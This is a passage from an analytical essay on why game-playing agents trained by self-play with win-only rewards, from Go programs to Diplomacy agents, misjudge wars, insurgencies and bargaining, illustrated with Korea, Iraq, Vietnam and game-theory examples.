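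About three-quarters of the 189 rounds of talks in Min's data failed to end the war. Some governments negotiate to gain time. In October 2022, Ukraine refused a Russian call for a ceasefire and talks because it feared that Russia would use the pause to conscript soldiers and prepare an offensive. Russian sources later confirmed that this was the plan. A win-only agent that could negotiate but got no credit for a settlement would use talks only to gain time in this way.

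### Slack and wild play in Go

Go programs show how treating all wins alike, and all losses alike, changes play, because Go has a score that doesn't affect the reward. One of the best examples is from March 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol four games to one. Irpan (2016), writing during the match, noted that commentators were puzzled by moves in the second game that seemed to give up points for nothing. Irpan attributed these moves to AlphaGo's objective, which was to win by any margin.

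Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019), in *SAI*, give a formula that makes the problem clear. They model the chance of winning as

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(α + x)))

where α is the player's expected lead in points, x is any bonus points and β measures how certain the lead is. With β at 0.5 and no bonus, carelessly giving up three points has these effects:

| Lead before the mistake | Chance of winning before | Chance of winning after |
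|---|---|---|
| 20 points ahead | 99.995% | 99.980% |
| Level | 50% | 18% |
| 20 points behind | 0.005% | 0.001% |

A mistake that would greatly reduce the chance of winning an even game hardly changes it in a lopsided one. A program's estimates are too rough to detect such small differences, so in lopsided games it cannot tell good moves from bad ones. It will also give up three points to make a win very slightly safer, and it would do the same if the points stood for lives or towns.

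A losing program, by contrast, becomes less cautious. Suppose it has a 1% chance of winning if it plays solidly. A reckless attack has a 2% chance of winning, because the opponent might overlook the reply, but otherwise loses another 30 points. The program should attack, because a big defeat is no worse for it than a small one. Wu (2019) observes in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* that strong human players in many strategy games similarly prefer simple positions when they are winning and complicated ones when they are losing.

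AlphaGo's play got much worse in the fourth game once it was behind. Kierulf (2016), in *Wishful Thinking*, singles out moves 87 and 161, threats that Lee could easily answer and that lost points or future opportunities. The reward only partly explains these moves. A gamble that an expert is sure to see through is a poor way to maximise the chance of winning either, so the program was also misjudging its opponent's replies.

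Wu's program, KataGo, adds a value for the score. If x is the final margin in points, its utility is

sign(x) + c · (2/π) · arctan((x − x₀)/b)

The first term is the usual +1 or −1. In the second, x₀ is the margin the program predicts at the start of its search for a move, b is the width of the board, and c, which was 0.4 for most of training, sets how much the score matters. On a full-sized board, finishing three points above expectation adds 0.04, as much as a rise of two percentage points in the chance of winning, so KataGo won't give up three points for a tiny gain in its chance of winning. Because the second term always lies between −0.4 and 0.4, every win is worth more than 0.6 and every loss less than −0.6. Wu wanted the program to be more useful for analysing human games and for playing with a handicap.

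SAI changes what it tries to maximise during its search. When it is far ahead, it can act as if its lead were smaller, so that points matter again. At the extreme setting, it treats every position as even and tries to gain as many points as it can. Morandin and colleagues tested this on a small board. Playing White against a much weaker version of the program, the strongest versions normally won by an average of 7.5 points. With the extreme setting, they increased that margin by 23.7 points and won almost as often. Against equally strong opponents, the setting reduced their wins much more, because they took risks for points they didn't need. Using it only when the chance of winning was above 70% kept much of the gain in score and most of the wins.

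These fixes let a program distinguish a narrow win from a wide one. Giving partial outcomes different values is one step towards scoring a settlement, but Go remains zero-sum, so the players still have no common interest in stopping.

### Why resigning is different from surrendering

Go programs can resign, and during training AlphaGo Zero did so when its estimated chance of winning fell below a threshold. DeepMind's software adjusted the threshold automatically to keep the share of resigned games that the program could have won below 5%. To measure that share, the software disabled resignation in a tenth of the games and played them to the end.

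AlphaGo Zero's resignation rule existed only to save computing time. Resigning scored −1, the same as playing to the end and losing, and the winner got +1 either way. The loser could not offer to stop in exchange for keeping a corner of the board, and the winner would have gained nothing by agreeing. By contrast, a government that surrenders can save its people from further harm, and it can ask for terms because the victor also wants to avoid a final battle.

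Resignation also affects what a program learns. Morandin and colleagues point out that a resigned game has no defined score, so they had to estimate what the final margin would have been. KataGo plays its training games to the end. Once the losing side's chance of winning stays below 5% for several turns, KataGo searches less deeply and keeps fewer of the positions for training, but Wu notes that it still learns from them because there are points left to play for. A simulated war that stops as soon as the winner is clear would omit much of the period when the sides settle terms.

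### Leaders who gamble on continued war

Some human leaders have payoffs much like the agent's. George Downs and David Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, analyse a leader whose citizens will remove him if a war goes badly. This threat discourages leaders from starting reckless wars. But once a war is going badly, a leader who expects to be removed anyway has little to lose by continuing, even if victory is very unlikely.

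In a hypothetical example, a country losing a war can either accept a modest defeat or fight on with a 10% chance of victory and a 90% chance of disaster.

| | Victory | Modest defeat | Disaster | Value of fighting on | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The country** | 10 | −2 | −10 | −8 | Settle |
| **A leader who would survive a modest defeat** | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.1 | Settle |
| **A leader whom any defeat would ruin** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | Fight on |
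| **A win-only agent** | 1 | −1 | −1 | −0.8 | Fight on |

The last two make the same choice for the same reason: a disaster is no worse for them than a modest defeat. (If the designer scored a settlement as a draw, the agent would accept any terms at all, as B would in the earlier dispute over territory.)

Hein Goemans (2000) asks in *War and Punishment* which leaders are in this position. In Goemans's account, dictators can often use repression to keep power after a modest defeat, and democratic leaders who lose office can usually go home safely. The leaders in most danger run regimes between these two, which shut out much of the population but cannot fully repress it. They may face exile, prison or death after even a modest defeat. Goemans uses this to explain why Germany's leaders in the First World War increased their demands as their prospects worsened. A small gain would not have satisfied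 the groups that threatened them at home, so they needed a large one.

The resemblance to a win-only agent has limits. An opponent may be able to offer a frightened leader safe exile or immunity, and a leader may be able to present modest terms at home as a victory. Neither option is open to an agent whose reward depends only on who won.

### Korea, 1950 to 1953

The Korean War shows why the definition of winning matters. On 25 June 1950, North Korea invaded the South across the 38th parallel, the line that divided the two states. The United States led a United Nations force whose original aim was to repel the attack. In September, UN troops landed at Inchon, behind North Korean lines, and broke the invasion. By the end of the month, the UN force had recaptured Seoul and largely achieved that aim.

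President Truman then had to decide whether to stop at the 38th parallel. His administration had already approved operations north of it, provided that neither China nor the Soviet Union had intervened or threatened to. In late September, the administration ordered the commander, General Douglas MacArthur, to destroy the North Korean army. On 3 October, Zhou Enlai told the Indian ambassador that China would enter the war if American troops crossed the parallel. Most US officials thought he was bluffing, and the main American force crossed about a week later, now with the goal of uniting Korea.

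Suppose, for illustration, that restoring the South was worth 10 to the United States and uniting Korea was worth 15. If China intervened, the war would end back at the parallel after further American losses worth 12, for a total of 10 − 12 = −2. If q is the chance of Chinese intervention, crossing the parallel is worth 15(1 − q) − 2q, or 15 − 17q. This is more than the 10 from stopping at the parallel only if q is below about 29%.

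A win-only agent would cross even if q were 99%. If it stopped at the parallel, the enemy would still be in the field, so it would not have won. If it crossed and China intervened, the war would end at the same parallel, with the same reward as stopping. Crossing could therefore raise the agent's reward but never lower it, whether the designer scored an end at the parallel as a draw or a loss.

But Truman may not have reasoned like such an agent. In October, the CIA judged that a full-scale Chinese intervention was unlikely that year. If the chance had been below 29%, crossing would have been sensible on these numbers, so the mistake may have been in the estimate rather than the aim. Crossing also had a defensive reason, since a North Korean army left intact could attack again.

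Chinese troops entered Korea in October, and by January 1951 they had driven the UN force south of Seoul. MacArthur wanted to extend the war to China and wrote that "there is no substitute for victory." Truman dismissed him in April and accepted that the war might end near the parallel. China also lowered its demands. According to Korean War Online, China had wanted UN forces out of Korea, Taiwan returned and a seat at the United Nations. It obtained none of these in the armistice.

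The talks began on 10 July 1951, and the two sides spent two weeks arguing over the agenda. In November they provisionally agreed on a line, but then they could not agree on prisoners. In May 1952, the Communist side was offering to exchange the 12,000 prisoners it held for all 132,000 held by the UN, according to Korean War Online. Many of the UN's prisoners did not want to go home. The United States insisted on giving them a choice, and Truman refused to buy an armistice by "turning over human beings for slaughter and slavery", as The Diplomat's *The Long Road to the Korean War Armistice* (2018) recounts.

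The UN side suspended the talks in October 1952, and they did not fully resume until April 1953. *The Hijacked War* estimates that Chinese prisoners' refusal to return prolonged the war by fifteen months. Limited aims therefore don't guarantee a short war. The governments had settled most of the territorial question, but each cared about how the prisoners' choice would reflect on its cause. A neutral commission eventually took charge of those who refused to go home. Historians disagree about what broke the deadlock. Possible causes include Stalin's death in March 1953 and hints from the new US president, Eisenhower, that he might use nuclear weapons.

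According to *Words of War*, the final round of talks ended on 27 July 1953, when the two sides signed the armistice. The front was close to where the war had begun, and several million people were dead. Alexander argues in *Korea* that the United States had fought two wars, winning one against North Korea and losing the other to China. The United States had achieved its aim of June 1950 but not its aim of October. A designer who rewarded an agent for "winning" the Korean War would have to choose which aim defined a win.

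### When a limited aim leaves a threat in place

One objection to limited aims is the commitment problem that an enemy left standing can recover and fight again. Suppose that destroying the enemy would mean an extra loss of 8, while leaving it in place risks a later war with a loss of 15. If the chance of that war is above 8/15, or 53%, total victory has the lower expected loss. Guarding against the enemy in the meantime also takes resources, which lowers the threshold.

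Critics of limited war aims usually cite Iraq, where they think President George H. W. Bush ended the 1991 war too early. That February, a US-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait, as the United Nations had authorised, and Bush stopped the ground war after 100 hours. Saddam Hussein stayed in power, and much of his elite Republican Guard escaped. In March his forces crushed uprisings by Iraqi Shia and Kurds, killing tens of thousands. The United States spent the next twelve years enforcing sanctions and patrolling Iraqi skies, then invaded in 2003.

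Bush and his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, replied in *A World Transformed* (1998) that marching on Baghdad would have broken up the coalition and left the United States occupying a hostile country. The 2003 war gives this argument some support. US forces took Baghdad in three weeks, but no Iraqi government remained able to order its supporters to stop fighting, and the United States then disbanded the Iraqi army. About 4,500 American troops died in Iraq between 2003 and 2011, compared with about 150 killed in action in 1991. An occupation in 1991 might have gone better, with more allies and an Iraqi army that had just been beaten. But the threat Bush left in place was smaller than US officials later believed, because Iraq had destroyed its weapons of mass destruction programme soon after the 1991 war.

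## Adversaries who want something other than victory

Both sides could claim to have won the 1991 war because they had wanted different things. Cantwell (2003), in *Can Two Person Zero Sum Game Theory Improve Military Decision-Making*, explains that the coalition had achieved everything it set out to do, while Saddam Hussein's government regarded the war as a victory because it had withstood the coalition's attacks and stayed in power.

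Two sides have asymmetric goals when one side's payoff is not the negative of the other's. A weaker side may want only to survive, as Saddam did, or to exhaust its opponent's patience, as North Vietnam did. Some governments fight for prestige. When Egypt attacked Israeli positions along the Suez Canal in 1973, President Sadat wanted to restore his country's standing and restart diplomacy, and did not expect to conquer Israel. Israel had surrounded one of his armies by the end of the fighting, but by 1979 he had a treaty that returned the Sinai Peninsula. Others hope to draw in an ally. Indonesia gained its independence from the Netherlands in 1949 after the United States threatened to cut off Dutch Marshall Plan aid.

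Two players can have different tasks without having asymmetric goals. If one must capture a fort within 100 turns and the other must hold it, one wins exactly when the other loses, and self-play can work in that case. Problems arise for self-play when some outcomes are better or worse for both players.

### Winning every battle

In this invented example, an outside power occupies a territory that insurgents want to govern. Control is worth 6 to the outside power and 12 to the insurgents. If the insurgents fight in the open, the outside power crushes them with losses of 1, and they lose 4 in lives. If they raid and hide, they still lose every fight, and their losses reach 8 over five years. But the outside power also suffers losses of 5, and its voters then make it leave.

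The outside power could instead leave at once, or leave and rent a port from the new government, which would benefit both sides. The battle score, as a simple war game might record it, is +1 for the side that wins the fighting and −1 for the side that loses it or gives way.

| Outcome | Battle score (outside power, insurgents) | Payoff to the outside power | Payoff to the insurgents |
|---|---|---|---|
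| Insurgents fight in the open and lose | +1, −1 | 5 | −4 |
| Insurgents raid and lose every fight; the outside power leaves after five years | +1, −1 | −5 | 4 |
| The outside power leaves at once | −1, +1 | 0 | 12 |
| The outside power leaves and rents a port | −1, +1 | 3 | 14 |

If the outside power stays, the insurgents will raid, because they prefer a payoff of 4 to one of −4. Staying is therefore the outside power's worst option and renting the port is its best, but an agent that maximises the battle score will stay.

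This conflict is not zero-sum, since the payoffs from the two peaceful outcomes add up to 12 and 17. A designer who looked only at the fighting might reasonably call it zero-sum, because the payoffs from the two wars add up to 1 and −1.

### Interests, strategies and aims

For a long time, colonial armies mostly got the outcome in the first row. France held Indochina for more than sixty years with a locally based army of about 15,000. After 1946 it sent nearly 200,000 men and lost. *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (Mack, 1975) tries to explain this reversal by comparing such wars, including those in Algeria, Cyprus and Vietnam.

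Mack starts from the premise that none of these insurgents could invade the country they were fighting, so they could not defeat it militarily. The war was total for them but limited for the outside power, whose survival was not at stake. A government puts a total war ahead of everything else, but a limited war competes with other uses of money and political attention, and people start to ask why they should pay for it. At the peak of the ground war in Vietnam, US troops there made up less than a quarter of one per cent of the American population, and the limits on sending more were political.

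In Mack's account, the insurgents should therefore try to provoke the outside power into sending more troops. An occupying army is vulnerable to attack if it spreads out to hold territory, but it leaves other areas unguarded if it concentrates. More troops would solve this problem but increase the war's burden at home. Henry Kissinger had summed up this kind of contest in 1969, writing that "the guerrilla wins if he does not lose."

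Battles mattered mainly through their political effects. The French garrison that surrendered at Dien Bien Phu in 1954 made up only 3% of French forces in Indochina, but the defeat destroyed the French government's ability to continue the war. The communist side lost the Tet offensive of 1968 in terms of casualties, but the offensive led President Johnson not to stand for re-election, and Washington refused a military request for 200,000 more men. French paratroopers destroyed the nationalists' network in Algiers, partly through torture. The nationalists never regained the military initiative, but reports of the torture helped turn French opinion against the war, and France gave up Algeria within a few years.

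These cases show that an army can win its battles and lose the war. They are weaker evidence that unequal interests were the cause, because Mack mostly chose wars that the insurgents won and took the insurgents' military survival as given. He considered the number of such wars too small for the usual statistical tests. The Soviet Union crushed resistance in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, and Mack attributed its success to its strong security interests there and to how quickly it won.

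In *How the Weak Win Wars*, Arreguín-Toft (2001) argues that Mack put too much weight on interests. Strong states often persuade themselves that a distant war is vital. Britain fought two small Boer republics from 1899 to 1902 because it believed its hold on India, and so its empire, depended on the sea route around southern Africa. Mack's theory also doesn't explain why some unequal wars end quickly, or why weak sides have won more often over time even when the gap in power is the same.

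Arreguín-Toft argues instead that outcomes depend on how the two sides' strategies interact. A direct strategy targets the opponent's armed forces, and an indirect one targets its will to fight. Guerrilla warfare is indirect, and so is what he calls barbarism, which mostly means systematic attacks on civilians. He predicts that the stronger side will win when both use the same approach, because nothing then offsets its advantage in power. When the approaches differ, the war should drag on and favour the weaker side.

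He tested this on wars from 1800 to 1998, measuring each side's power by multiplying its population by the size of its armed forces. A war counted as unequal if one side's result was at least ten times the other's. The weaker side won nearly 30% of these unequal wars.

| | Strong side won | Weak side won | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same approach | 76% | 24% | 2.7 years |
| Different approaches | 37% | 63% | 4.9 years |

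The difference is large, but his figures for each half-century imply that the two sides used different approaches in only about 22 of 170 wars. If so, weak sides won about 14 of those wars and about 36 of the others, so most of their victories came in wars where the theory predicted that the strong side would win.

Arreguín-Toft's results also depend partly on how he coded the wars. He counted stalemates and unfinished wars as losses for the strong side. When either side changed strategy during a war, he generally used the final combination of strategies, which may partly reflect who was already winning.

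His theory also implies that attacking civilians can defeat guerrillas by destroying the support they depend on. He warns that such attacks may provoke opposition at home or bring in other countries. Algiers illustrates the first danger. An agent that cared only about winning the campaign would give no weight to the victims, and it would also ignore the political danger unless its simulator included it.

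*War Aims and War Outcomes* (Sullivan 2007) looks instead at what the strong side is trying to achieve. The aim affects how much military strength and resolve each matter, and how well a government can predict what victory will require. Taking a city depends mostly on military strength, which is fairly easy to estimate, but getting a population to obey depends on how much it will endure, which is harder to estimate.

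In Sullivan's 2008 follow-up, summarised in Scholars Strategy Network's *Patricia L. Sullivan*, when brute force could achieve the aim, major powers' military interventions lasted 15 months on average and 75% succeeded. When the aim required the target to comply, they lasted 36 months on average and fewer than half eventually achieved their main political objective. Governments choose their aims, so the two groups may differ in other ways, but the gap is what one would expect if getting a target to comply is harder than seizing its territory.

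The three explanations often fit the same war. In Vietnam, the United States had less at stake than its opponent, fought guerrillas with conventional forces and needed Hanoi to comply. The 2003 war in Iraq separates the explanations a little better, because US forces overthrew the government quickly but struggled for years to establish an order that Iraqis would accept. The United States had far greater military power throughout, so a theory that derives interests from power does not easily explain the contrast, although Mack could reply that a quick war ends before opposition can grow. Arreguín-Toft would point to the shift from conventional defence to insurgency. Sullivan would emphasise the change from an aim that force could achieve to one that needed cooperation.

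If Arreguín-Toft is right, the designer of an agent could solve much of the problem by adding guerrilla tactics and long wars to the simulator, and the agent could still play to win. If Mack or Sullivan is right, the designer would have to model what each side values, including what it would accept in return for stopping.

### Why self-play hides the difference

In zero-sum self-play, every training opponent's reward is the negative of the agent's. Suppose an agent learns the occupation game from the battle score. The copy that plays the insurgents gets −1 whether it fights in the open or raids, so it has no reason to learn to raid. The agent may therefore rarely face raids, the strategy a real opponent would use. Even when it does, the battle score counts five years of raids as a win for the agent.

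Testing the agent against other copies would not reveal the mistake, because the tests use the same score. An agent could win every evaluation game and still choose the worst option in the table. The agents in AlphaStar's league that specialised in finding weaknesses were also trained to win, so none would have stopped fighting in exchange for a port.

The agent would also misread a real opponent's moves. If insurgents attack a strong position and lose heavily, an agent that expects them to care about winning battles will treat the attack as a blunder. It may respond by sending more troops, which is what the insurgents wanted. Sending them doesn't lower the agent's reward, because the reward doesn't account for taxes or voters' reactions.

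People make this mistake too. Mack quotes the strategist Fred Iklé, who observed that military professionals tend to count units destroyed and ground gained, and may think it improper to ask whether these successes will improve how the war ends. But officers can at least read about the war in Algeria, while a self-play agent learns only from the games it plays.

A designer could write Kissinger's rule into the game by declaring the insurgents the winners if they are still fighting after five years. The game would remain zero-sum, and through self-play, one side would probably learn to raid and the other to hunt raiders. This would be an improvement, but the five-year limit stands in for voters' patience, which depends on how the outside power fights. A fixed limit would not account for the possibility that a larger army would use up that patience sooner. The port would also still have no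 value to the agent.

### What minimax play protects

The minimax guarantee holds whatever the opponent wants, even in mixed-motive games, as long as it is computed from the agent's own payoff. A defender of self-play can therefore argue that asymmetric goals shouldn't matter. But in the occupation game, an agent trained on the battle score can guarantee a score of +1 by staying, even against raiders, while the outside power still ends up with −5.

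Now suppose the designer gives the agent the real payoffs and it plans for the worst case. Staying could bring a payoff of −5, while leaving at once guarantees 0. Renting the port is worth 3 if the insurgents keep the deal, but they could seize the port and kill its garrison, which would leave the outside power with −6. The agent therefore leaves at once. This is much better than five years of war, so most of the damage came from the wrong payoff.

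The agent has still passed up a good deal. Suppose that seizing the port would leave the insurgents with 10, because they would lose the rent and have to fight again, and that keeping the agreement would give them 14. They could break it, but they have no reason to. If c is the chance that they do so anyway, renting is worth 3(1 − c) − 6c, or 3 − 9c, to the outside power, which is better than leaving at once if c is below 1/3. To see this, the agent has to estimate what the insurgents want as well as list what they can do.

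### Capabilities and intentions

Military planners debated this question long before self-play. Under US doctrine in the early 1950s, a commander was to choose the course of action with the greatest promise of success in view of what the enemy was capable of doing. CIA's *Notes on Intelligence Estimates* describes how the commander examines each available line of action against each enemy capability. In *Military Decision and Game Theory*, Haywood (1954) argued that this approach was much like von Neumann's solution for zero-sum games, and analysed two Second World War battle decisions to show it.

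One was the Battle of the Bismarck Sea. In early 1943 a Japanese convoy was about to sail from Rabaul to Lae, in New Guinea, and could pass north or south of the island of New Britain. American commanders had to decide where to concentrate their search aircraft. In the usual version of the game, the payoff is the number of days the Americans would have for bombing the convoy.

| | Convoy goes north | Convoy goes south |
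|---|---|---|
| **Search north** | 2 | 2 |
| **Search south** | 1 | 3 |

Searching north guaranteed the Americans two days of bombing, and taking the northern route limited them to two. Both sides chose north, as game theory recommends. Searching south would have gained the Americans a day if the convoy went south and lost them a day if it went north, so it would have made sense only if they were more than 50% sure the convoy would go south. Haywood called the existing doctrine conservative, and valued game theory partly as a way to measure the risk of acting on an estimate of the enemy's intentions.

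The Bismarck Sea example suits minimax well, since the Japanese wanted to avoid bombing about as much as the Americans wanted to inflict it. But the Americans did not base their plans on Japanese capabilities alone. *Battle Strategies in the Bismarck Sea* (Bainbridge, 2016) notes that they already knew from radio intercepts where the convoy would start, where it was going and when the invasion would take place. They therefore had to plan for the worst only about the route.

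Haywood thought the match between theory and practice supported both. Zagare and Slantchev write in *Game Theory and Other Modeling Approaches* that this early work had little or no impact on the study of international relations. John Nash's more general idea of equilibrium and Schelling's work later helped researchers turn to mixed-motive games. Schelling considered the coexistence of conflict and common interest one of the main points of *The Strategy of Conflict*.

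Military analysts had lost enthusiasm too. In *Games and Simulations*, Dalkey (1964) recalls that researchers at the RAND Corporation, which advised the US military, had liked minimax because it offered a safe strategy that could only gain from an enemy's mistakes. But interesting military games were too hard to solve, and military games other than tactical situations and battles "are generally not zero-sum." In a nuclear war, for example, both sides could lose disastrously.

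Self-play has since made many large games far easier to solve, but it doesn't address the second problem. Dalkey's own model shows how much depends on the payoffs. In it, two nuclear powers each decide how many of their weapons to aim at the enemy's weapons and how many at its cities and industry. In a crude version where the only outcomes are wins, draws and catastrophes, each side does at least as well by attacking cities and industry, whatever the other does, so both are destroyed.

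Dalkey then assumed that each side cares more about additional damage as damage approaches a catastrophic level. With this assumption, the symmetric example has an equilibrium in which each side aims 37.5% of its forces at the other's weapons and neither suffers catastrophic damage. Changing the payoffs removes the dilemma even though neither side has gained a new capability. Dalkey warned that this payoff function was probably a vast oversimplification of what nations want.

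Cantwell, a US Army officer, revived Haywood's case in 2003. The argument is that whatever an enemy intends to do must be among the things it can do, so a plan that covers all its capabilities also covers its intentions. Haywood had cited Pearl Harbor as a failure to prepare for something Japan could do. Cantwell added the example of Millennium Challenge, a US exercise. The force playing the enemy used small ships to destroy nearly the whole American fleet early on, and the organisers had to restart the exercise. Some critics blamed planners for neglecting enemy capabilities.

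These are good reasons to consider capabilities. But Cantwell concedes that commanders seldom have enough forces to guard against every capability and still concentrate for an attack. They have to judge which threats are likely, which means considering the enemy's intentions too.

Cantwell's main example also shows how payoffs can leave out what matters. In the example, set in East Prussia in 1914, the German army has four options and the Russian army has six, and Cantwell ranks the 24 combinations from best to worst for Germany. Solved by computer, the game has the Germans fall back and defend along the Vistula River 92.3% of the time and attack in the north 7.7% of the time. These percentages mean little, because they are calculated as if the ranks measured how much better one outcome is than another.

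Cantwell also acknowledges that the ranking covers only physical effects on the opposing force, and that political pressure made a retreat to the Vistula extremely undesirable. The Germans attacked in the south, the option with the lowest guaranteed rank, and destroyed a Russian army at Tannenberg.

Cantwell answers the objection that both sides claimed victory in 1991 by suggesting that differing goals matter more for strategy than for tactics, where one side's loss directly benefits the other. Dalkey had made nearly the same distinction forty years earlier. With this distinction, minimax still has a large role in planning a battle, but whether to fight, and what to offer instead, depends on what the opponent wants. For conflicts between states with weapons of mass destruction, Davis and Bracken (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for Wargaming and Modeling*, want AI to help players and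 simulated agents understand how an adversary might see the situation, including what it might have misunderstood.

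## Self-play in games with room for agreement

When two players can both gain from a deal, an agent trained by self-play may learn terms that other players refuse. The problem appears even in the ultimatum game, which *Multi-issue Bargaining with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, 2020) describes as single-round bargaining. One player proposes how to split a prize, and the other can only accept or reject. If the responder rejects the split, both get nothing. Fearon's simplest model of war has the same structure, except that the sides fight after a rejection.

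### Many equilibria in the ultimatum game

Suppose the prize is 10 coins and the responder refuses any offer below some minimum. The proposer's best reply is to offer exactly that minimum. The responder then has no reason to change its rule, because it already accepts the only offer it will see. This holds whether the minimum is 0, 5 or 10 coins, so every split is a Nash equilibrium.

Game theorists usually dismiss most of these equilibria because a responder who is offered 1 coin loses by refusing it. But in laboratory experiments, people reject offers of around 20% of the prize about half the time, and proposers commonly offer 40% or 50%.

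Suppose one training run produces an agent that offers 2 coins and accepts 2 or more, while another produces an agent that offers 5 and rejects anything less.

| Proposer | Responder | Proposer gets | Responder gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offers 2 | Accepts 2 or more | 8 | 2 |
| Offers 5 | Accepts 5 or more | 5 | 5 |
| Offers 2 | Accepts 5 or more | 0 | 0 |
| Offers 5 | Accepts 2 or more | 5 | 5 |

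Each agent averages 5 coins against copies of itself when they alternate roles, so the two agents have equal self-play scores. When they play each other, each averages only 2.5 coins. Against people who reject an offer of 2 coins half the time, the first agent averages 0.5 × 8 = 4 coins as proposer, less than the 5 it would get from an even split. Planning for the worst case doesn't help, because neither player can guarantee itself more than zero coins.

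Self-play can still find good deals. Chang trained neural networks to bargain over many rounds and found that they learned to cooperate with their own copies in a game where the players could earn interest. Against opponents that matched their concessions, some networks obtained fairer splits by making threats that would have left them worse off if carried out. The threats worked on these opponents even though standard theory treats them as empty. The deal an agent should aim for therefore depends on its opponents, and it can't learn from self-play which opponents it will meet.

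### Diplomacy's rules and scoring

Researchers have studied this problem most closely in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players control the European powers on the eve of the First World War. The map has 75 provinces, and 34 of them contain supply centres. Each player starts with three or four centres and the same number of units. A player with more centres can build more units, and whoever controls 18 centres wins.

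All players write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. A unit can hold its province, move to a neighbouring one, carry an army across water or support another unit, including another player's. All units are equally strong, and only one can occupy a province.

*Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of why players need each other. If France and Germany each send one unit to Burgundy, neither gets in. If a second French unit in Marseilles supports the move, France gets in because it has two units against Germany's one. Italy can cut off that support by attacking Marseilles, so Germany needs Italy's help to keep France out.

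In the original game, the players negotiate privately before each turn, and nothing they say is binding. The "no-press" version allows no messages, so players can communicate only through their moves.

The game can also end in a draw if all the surviving players agree. Under a common scoring rule, a player with C centres then receives

C² / (the sum of the squares of every player's centres)

These scores always add up to 1. Suppose three players are left with 12, 12 and 10 centres. A draw would give them 37%, 37% and 26%. If the first two ally and each take four centres from the third, the counts become 16, 16 and 2, and a draw would give the allies about 49.6% each and the third player 0.8%. Both allies have gained, though the total hasn't changed. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) therefore calls the game zero-sum while noting that its players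 have to negotiate coalitions.

### Why a fixed total is not enough

In a two-player zero-sum game, the amounts the two sides can guarantee themselves add up to everything at stake. With more players, these guarantees can be nearly worthless. Suppose three players divide a prize by majority vote. Any two can shut out the third, so no player can guarantee themselves any share, even though the players always divide the whole prize.

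Equilibrium strategies are also no longer interchangeable. Two allies in Diplomacy can agree that the first will attack and the second will support, or the other way round. Either plan works, but if each ally follows a different one, both may give support and nobody attacks. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) point out in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* that an order and its support have to match exactly, so an agent that has learned one convention may do badly among players who use another.

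Agents trained by self-play have beaten experts at six-player poker, so the number of players is not a problem in itself. Anthony and colleagues explain that poker players often fold until only two remain, and that the rules forbid collusion. In Diplomacy, two-player situations are rare and alliances are essential.

### From imitation to DORA

In 2019 Philip Paquette and colleagues trained an agent called DipNet to imitate the moves in about 150,000 human games. It easily beat the older programs, which followed hand-written rules. The team then tried to improve DipNet through self-play, but its overall rating did not rise. Bakhtin and colleagues reported that the self-play version did better among other self-play agents and worse among agents that imitated people.

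Anthony and colleagues, at DeepMind, were the first to use reinforcement learning to improve on imitation. Their agent also started by imitating human games. On each turn, it sampled possible orders for itself and likely orders for its opponents, and used a neural network to rate the resulting positions. It chose the orders with the highest average rating, and training moved its policy towards those choices. In some versions, the opponents' orders came from a mixture of past policies, which reduces the risk that training cycles through the same strategies. The trained agents beat DipNet, although an opponent that studied them could still exploit them.

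DORA, the agent in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, learned without any human games. On every turn, it searches for an equilibrium among a sample of plausible orders. It makes local changes to orders that look promising to find good ones it would otherwise overlook.

DORA first learned a two-player version in which France fights Austria on the full map. Over 26 games against top human players of this version, it averaged 87%, or 78% after a correction for luck. Self-play had produced superhuman play in a game with an enormous number of possible moves, although an agent trained only to exploit DORA beat it about 90% of the time.

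The same method produced very different results in the seven-player game. Bakhtin and colleagues placed one agent among six copies of another, so equal players would average 14.3%. SearchBot in the table is an earlier agent that learned from human games and looks one turn ahead.

| One agent | Six copies of | Score of the one agent |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
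| DORA | DORA from a separate training run | 3.2% or 7.5% |
| Agent that began with human games | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Agent that began with human games | DORA | 3.2% |

Each DORA training run likely settled on its own conventions, much like the two agents in the ultimatum game. This explains DORA's poor score against SearchBot better than weak play does, because SearchBot did far worse among copies of DORA, and two versions of DORA that differed only in their random starting points did badly against each other. Starting from human games led to conventions that worked much better with SearchBot.

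### How piKL keeps an agent close to human play

Starting from human games isn't enough if training then moves the agent away from them. An algorithm called piKL, which Jacob and colleagues introduced in 2022, gives the agent a continuing reason to stay close. Bakhtin and colleagues write player i's objective as

u(π, π₋ᵢ) − λ · D(π ‖ τ)

Here u is the expected reward when the player uses policy π and the others use π₋ᵢ. The anchor policy τ comes from a network trained to imitate people, and λ sets the size of the penalty for departing from it. The distance D, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is

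D(π ‖ τ) = the sum over actions a of π(a) · log(π(a) / τ(a))

It is zero when the two policies are the same, and grows as the player puts more weight on actions that people rarely choose. If the other players' policies are fixed and action a has expected reward Q(a), the best policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to

τ(a) · exp(Q(a) / λ)

Suppose people choose a familiar move 90% of the time and an odd one 10% of the time. The familiar move has an expected reward of 0.4 and the odd one 0.5.

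| λ | How often the player chooses the familiar move |
|---|---|
| 1 | 89% |
| 0.1 | 77% |
| 0.01 | 0.04% |

With a large λ the player behaves almost like a person, and with a small one it simply takes the better move.

The algorithm applies the penalty to every player while it searches, so it also predicts that the others will behave in roughly human ways. Jacob and colleagues found that these predictions could be at least as accurate as those of pure imitation, and that the resulting play was much stronger. People usually avoid terrible moves, and the reward term captures this better than imitation alone.

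Bakhtin and colleagues had the agent Diplodocus use a range of λ values to predict the other players' moves and a very small λ to choose its own. The agent therefore predicts fairly human behaviour from others but chooses its own moves almost entirely to maximise its reward. In the ultimatum game, an agent that planned this way would learn to offer more than 2 coins because it would predict that people would refuse 2.

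Two versions of Diplodocus played in a 2022 tournament of 200 no-press games with 62 human participants. Each game had one agent and six people, who didn't know which player was the agent.

| Player | Average score | Rank by Elo rating, out of 43 |
|---|---|---|
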